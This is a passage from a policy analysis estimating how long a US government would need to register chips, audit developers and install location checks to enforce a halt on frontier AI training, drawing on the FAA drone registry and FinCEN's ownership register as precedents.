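The registry also had a legal flaw. A 2012 law barred the FAA from making any new rule about model aircraft, and John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. In May 2017, 17 months after the registry opened, a federal appeals court struck down the requirement that hobbyists register. The FAA offered to refund their fees and delete their records. Congress restored the requirement that December, nearly seven months later. This did little harm to a drone registry, but a gap that long would give the owner of 1,400 H100s enough time to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

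Finding out where the drones were took much longer. The FAA required most registered drones to broadcast their position and an identifying number, but it did not begin enforcing the rule until March 2024, more than eight years after the registry opened. It had to write a technical standard, wait for manufacturers to build the equipment and give owners time to fit it. A government adding location checks to a chip registry would have to go through the same steps, although the chip industry has far fewer manufacturers.

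The company-ownership register took three years to open. Congress gave the Treasury a year to write the regulations, and the Treasury issued the main rule nine months late. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, then took another 15 months to open the register. It expected reports from about 32 million existing companies, which had until 1 January 2025 to file.

In December 2024, when roughly a third of the companies had filed, a judge in Texas suspended the law nationwide. An appeals court lifted the suspension, then reinstated it three days later. The Supreme Court intervened in January, but another Texas order kept the deadline on hold until February. In March, a few weeks after the new administration took office, the Treasury exempted American companies. That left perhaps 12,000 foreign ones and abandoned most of a register that the government had worked on for four years.

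A chip registry would be much smaller. Owners with 800 or more H100s probably number in the hundreds or low thousands, so the two months the FAA took to open its website are a better estimate of how long the paperwork would take than FinCEN's three years. But chip owners would have to supply serial numbers and locations. Large companies can also afford to sue on the first day, and FinCEN's ownership register is the closer precedent for what a hostile court or a new president could do.

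### Deadlines in AI measures

The deadlines in AI laws are not estimates of how long the work takes. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally allowed 180 days for location checks on exported chips, but by July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended this to a year. The June 2026 version offered by Huizenga gives the Commerce Department 210 days to study the options and report to Congress, another 60 to propose regulations, and then about three months to finish them.

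All three versions require the department to use techniques that are already feasible on the day the act passes, so the additional six months are mostly for consultation. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but points out that the department could act sooner. Even if the department takes the full year, the requirement will cover chips that companies export or transfer after it begins, but it will not by itself put location checks on chips already in foreign data centres.

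Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on remote access gives a 90-day grace period to data centres that already serve the restricted customers. The length of that period does not show how long officials spent writing the rule. When it ends, BIS will have many applications but will still have to find the data centres that did not apply.

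### A schedule for three levels of enforcement

The schedule below starts on the day a law takes effect and assumes no earlier preparation. The first level is an order to named companies, the second is compulsory declarations by chip owners and cloud providers, and the third adds inspections and location checks. The last column shows which periods have a direct precedent and which are inferred.

| Step | What it needs first | Time | Basis |
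|---|---|---|---|
| **Named companies** | | | |
| Serve the orders | A law and a list of names | Up to 3 days | June 2026 withdrawal took hours |
| Companies declare chips, models and runs | The orders | 1 to 2 weeks | Inference |
| Auditors check invoices and logs | The declarations and access | 3 to 10 weeks | Inference |
| **Compulsory declarations** | | | |
| Write the form and build the database | A legal definition of covered chips | 2 to 4 months | Drone registry took 2; upper end is inference |
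| Owners and cloud providers file | The form and database | 1 to 3 months | Existing drone owners had 2; range is inference |
| Officials match filings with shipments | The filings and chip designers' records | 3 to 5 months | Inference |
| **Checked records** | | | |
| Hire and train inspectors | Money | 9 to 18 months | Inference |
| Visit 500 large sites once | The filings and inspectors | 3 to 6 months | Inference |
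| Write and test location checks | A law covering domestic chips | 12 to 24 months | Chip Security Act allows 12; upper end is inference |
| Install them on chips in use | The filings and tested software | 6 to 12 months | Inference |

On these figures, named companies could stop within days, and auditors could confirm it in one to three months. A usable set of declarations would take six to twelve months. Inspectors could finish their first round of visits after 12 to 24 months, and location checks would cover most domestic chips after 18 to 36 months. Both can happen at the same time, so the third level would take 18 to 36 months.

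If Congress did not exempt the declarations from the ordinary procedures for surveys and regulations, public comments and reviews could add six to twelve months, for a total of one to two years. A court order could stop the process at any point, and the ranges in the table do not allow for that.

How long inspections take depends mainly on the number of inspectors. With the teams and field days assumed earlier, 300 inspectors would finish one round of 500 sites in three months. If the government could borrow only 50 from other agencies, the same round would take a year and a half.

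Location checks depend more on owners' cooperation. Scher and colleagues note that today's chips would need new firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, and that an owner could decline to install it. They suggest bundling it with essential security fixes. That would work on a company that wants its chips to stay secure and online, but not on an evader who has disconnected them.

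At the second level, officials would have no complete list of who else had enough chips to continue for at least six months after the named companies had stopped. In six months, a developer with 1,600 H100s could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP. If the declarations took a year, 800 H100s would be enough.

The government could narrow this gap by sending its first orders to the largest chip owners as well as the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI held about 78 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These seven companies could probably report their large customers within one to three months, because they already bill those customers. A developer that nobody had named would then have to look for chips among the remaining 22 per cent, some of which is in China.

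### Preparing before any decision to halt

A government can do much of this work before it decides whether to impose a moratorium. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to regulate before they know whether they will need it, because institutions take a long time to set up. They favour reporting duties, whistleblower protection and legal definitions that an agency can update faster than Congress can amend a statute.

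The cheapest way to prepare for a moratorium is to make sure records are kept. Congress could require chip designers, server makers and cloud companies to keep serial numbers and customer files for several years, but not yet to hand them over. An agency could write the census form and get it approved in advance. Rehman argues that the Chip Security Act should require, rather than just allow, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, because the record could later help verify a treaty.

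The AI Futures Project recommends choosing auditors now, agreeing what access each company will give them, and having the government and the companies rehearse. In a rehearsal, auditors could measure what share of a company's compute serves outside customers, with no penalty whatever the result. This would show which logs are missing and how long the check takes, and that would be better evidence than the inferred ranges above.

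The technology for checking chips without shutting them down would take the longest to develop. Scher described one candidate, a cap on how much data a group of chips can exchange with the outside. Suppose 64 H100s serve a chatbot and together write 100,000 tokens a second, which is less than a megabyte of text. With a limit of one gigabit a second, the chatbot would run normally, but ordinary training spread across several such groups would be far too slow, as in the earlier example of the business internet line.

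Methods such as DiLoCo would weaken the cap because they need far fewer exchanges. Scher listed the right group size and the right limit among the open questions. Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI and industry jointly lead a consortium to settle such questions, with test hardware, grants and prizes. If the consortium succeeded, countries could keep most of their chips running during an international halt.

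With this preparation, auditors could check the named companies in perhaps one to three weeks. Declarations might take two to four months, and a first round of inspections with working location checks might take six to twelve months. These estimates are also inferences, and they depend on having inspectors who are already trained and location software that already works on domestic chips.

If no halt ever came, the government would have spent a modest sum, about $150 million a year. CAISI's proposed budget accounts for $84 million of that. Another 75 people to run the records and train as inspectors would cost about $31 million at BIS's average cost per enforcement position, and 100 engineers working on verification would cost about $35 million. Only the CAISI figure comes from a published proposal; the other two are illustrative. A fee of $25 per chip could raise twice the total. Some of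 the spending would be useful even without a halt, because the same records and staff could help catch chip smugglers.

Winter and Bullock expect preparation to place negligible burdens on AI companies. That is plausible for record-keeping, but not for every pilot on the AI Futures Project's list. The group would like companies to start by using 5 to 20 per cent of their compute for safety research with published results. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, renting that much compute at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $880 million a year at 5 per cent and $3.5 billion at 20 per cent. Safety work the company already does would count towards this, and the research may be worth the money. But one of Fist and colleagues' tests for preparatory measures is that they cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. The pilot would fail that test unless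 the research proved valuable for other reasons.

Fist and colleagues also want to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. That risk is small for a census form kept on file and larger for a permanent inspectorate with access to every large data centre, so there is a case for training inspectors from other agencies and calling on them only when needed.

### What companies would do during the wait

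If Congress announced a halt with 120 days' notice, developers would have a strong reason to train as much as possible before the deadline. A company with a million H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, 40 times the threshold in the California and New York laws. The announcement might therefore lead to more capable models than would otherwise have been built, or at least to the same models sooner. To avoid this, the ban on training should take effect at once, with the declarations to follow.

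The declarations should also cover past holdings, because owners who know that a register is coming can sell chips to friendly companies, split them among subsidiaries below the cut-off or report them as scrapped. The law could require each owner to list what it held on a date before the bill became public, along with every transfer since. Officials could then trace the chips from any cluster that had shrunk suspiciously since that date. Buyers might also hoard chips in the hope that the government would exempt existing owners, and the list would at least show who had done so.

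Moving chips abroad is fairly easy. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes in total, which two large cargo planes could carry. Finding a building with 14 megawatts of power and cooling would take longer, unless the owner had reserved one in advance. BIS could quickly block the shipment under its existing powers if somebody told it about the flight. It would have much more trouble stopping an American developer from renting chips already overseas.

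When China banned Bitcoin mining, miners shipped machines to Kazakhstan and North America within months. According to the Cambridge data, the United States' share of the world's mining power rose from about 17 per cent in April 2021 to 35 per cent in August, though part of that rise came from a fall in the world total. AI clusters are harder to move, but a two-year preparation period would be long enough to build a new site.

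Waiting also makes the job bigger. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be more than six times as large after two years. The register's cut-off would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate used earlier, a cut-off of 800 H100s would have to drop to about 270 after one year and 90 after two to give the same protection. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument for tracking chips internationally now, even if governments are not yet convinced of the danger.

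During a long halt, idle chips would become a risk. The AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder", because developers could use the whole stock at once if an international agreement collapsed. Chips would have less time to accumulate during a domestic halt, since the United States could not stop alone for long without losing its lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project, which expects China to slow down too, estimates about a year.

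On either estimate, if the United States began a halt without preparation, it would probably lose its lead before inspectors finished their first round of visits. A prepared government could check most of its records within that year. Without that preparation, it would need an agreement with China to gain the time, and China would be unlikely to rely on American records that nobody had yet inspected.
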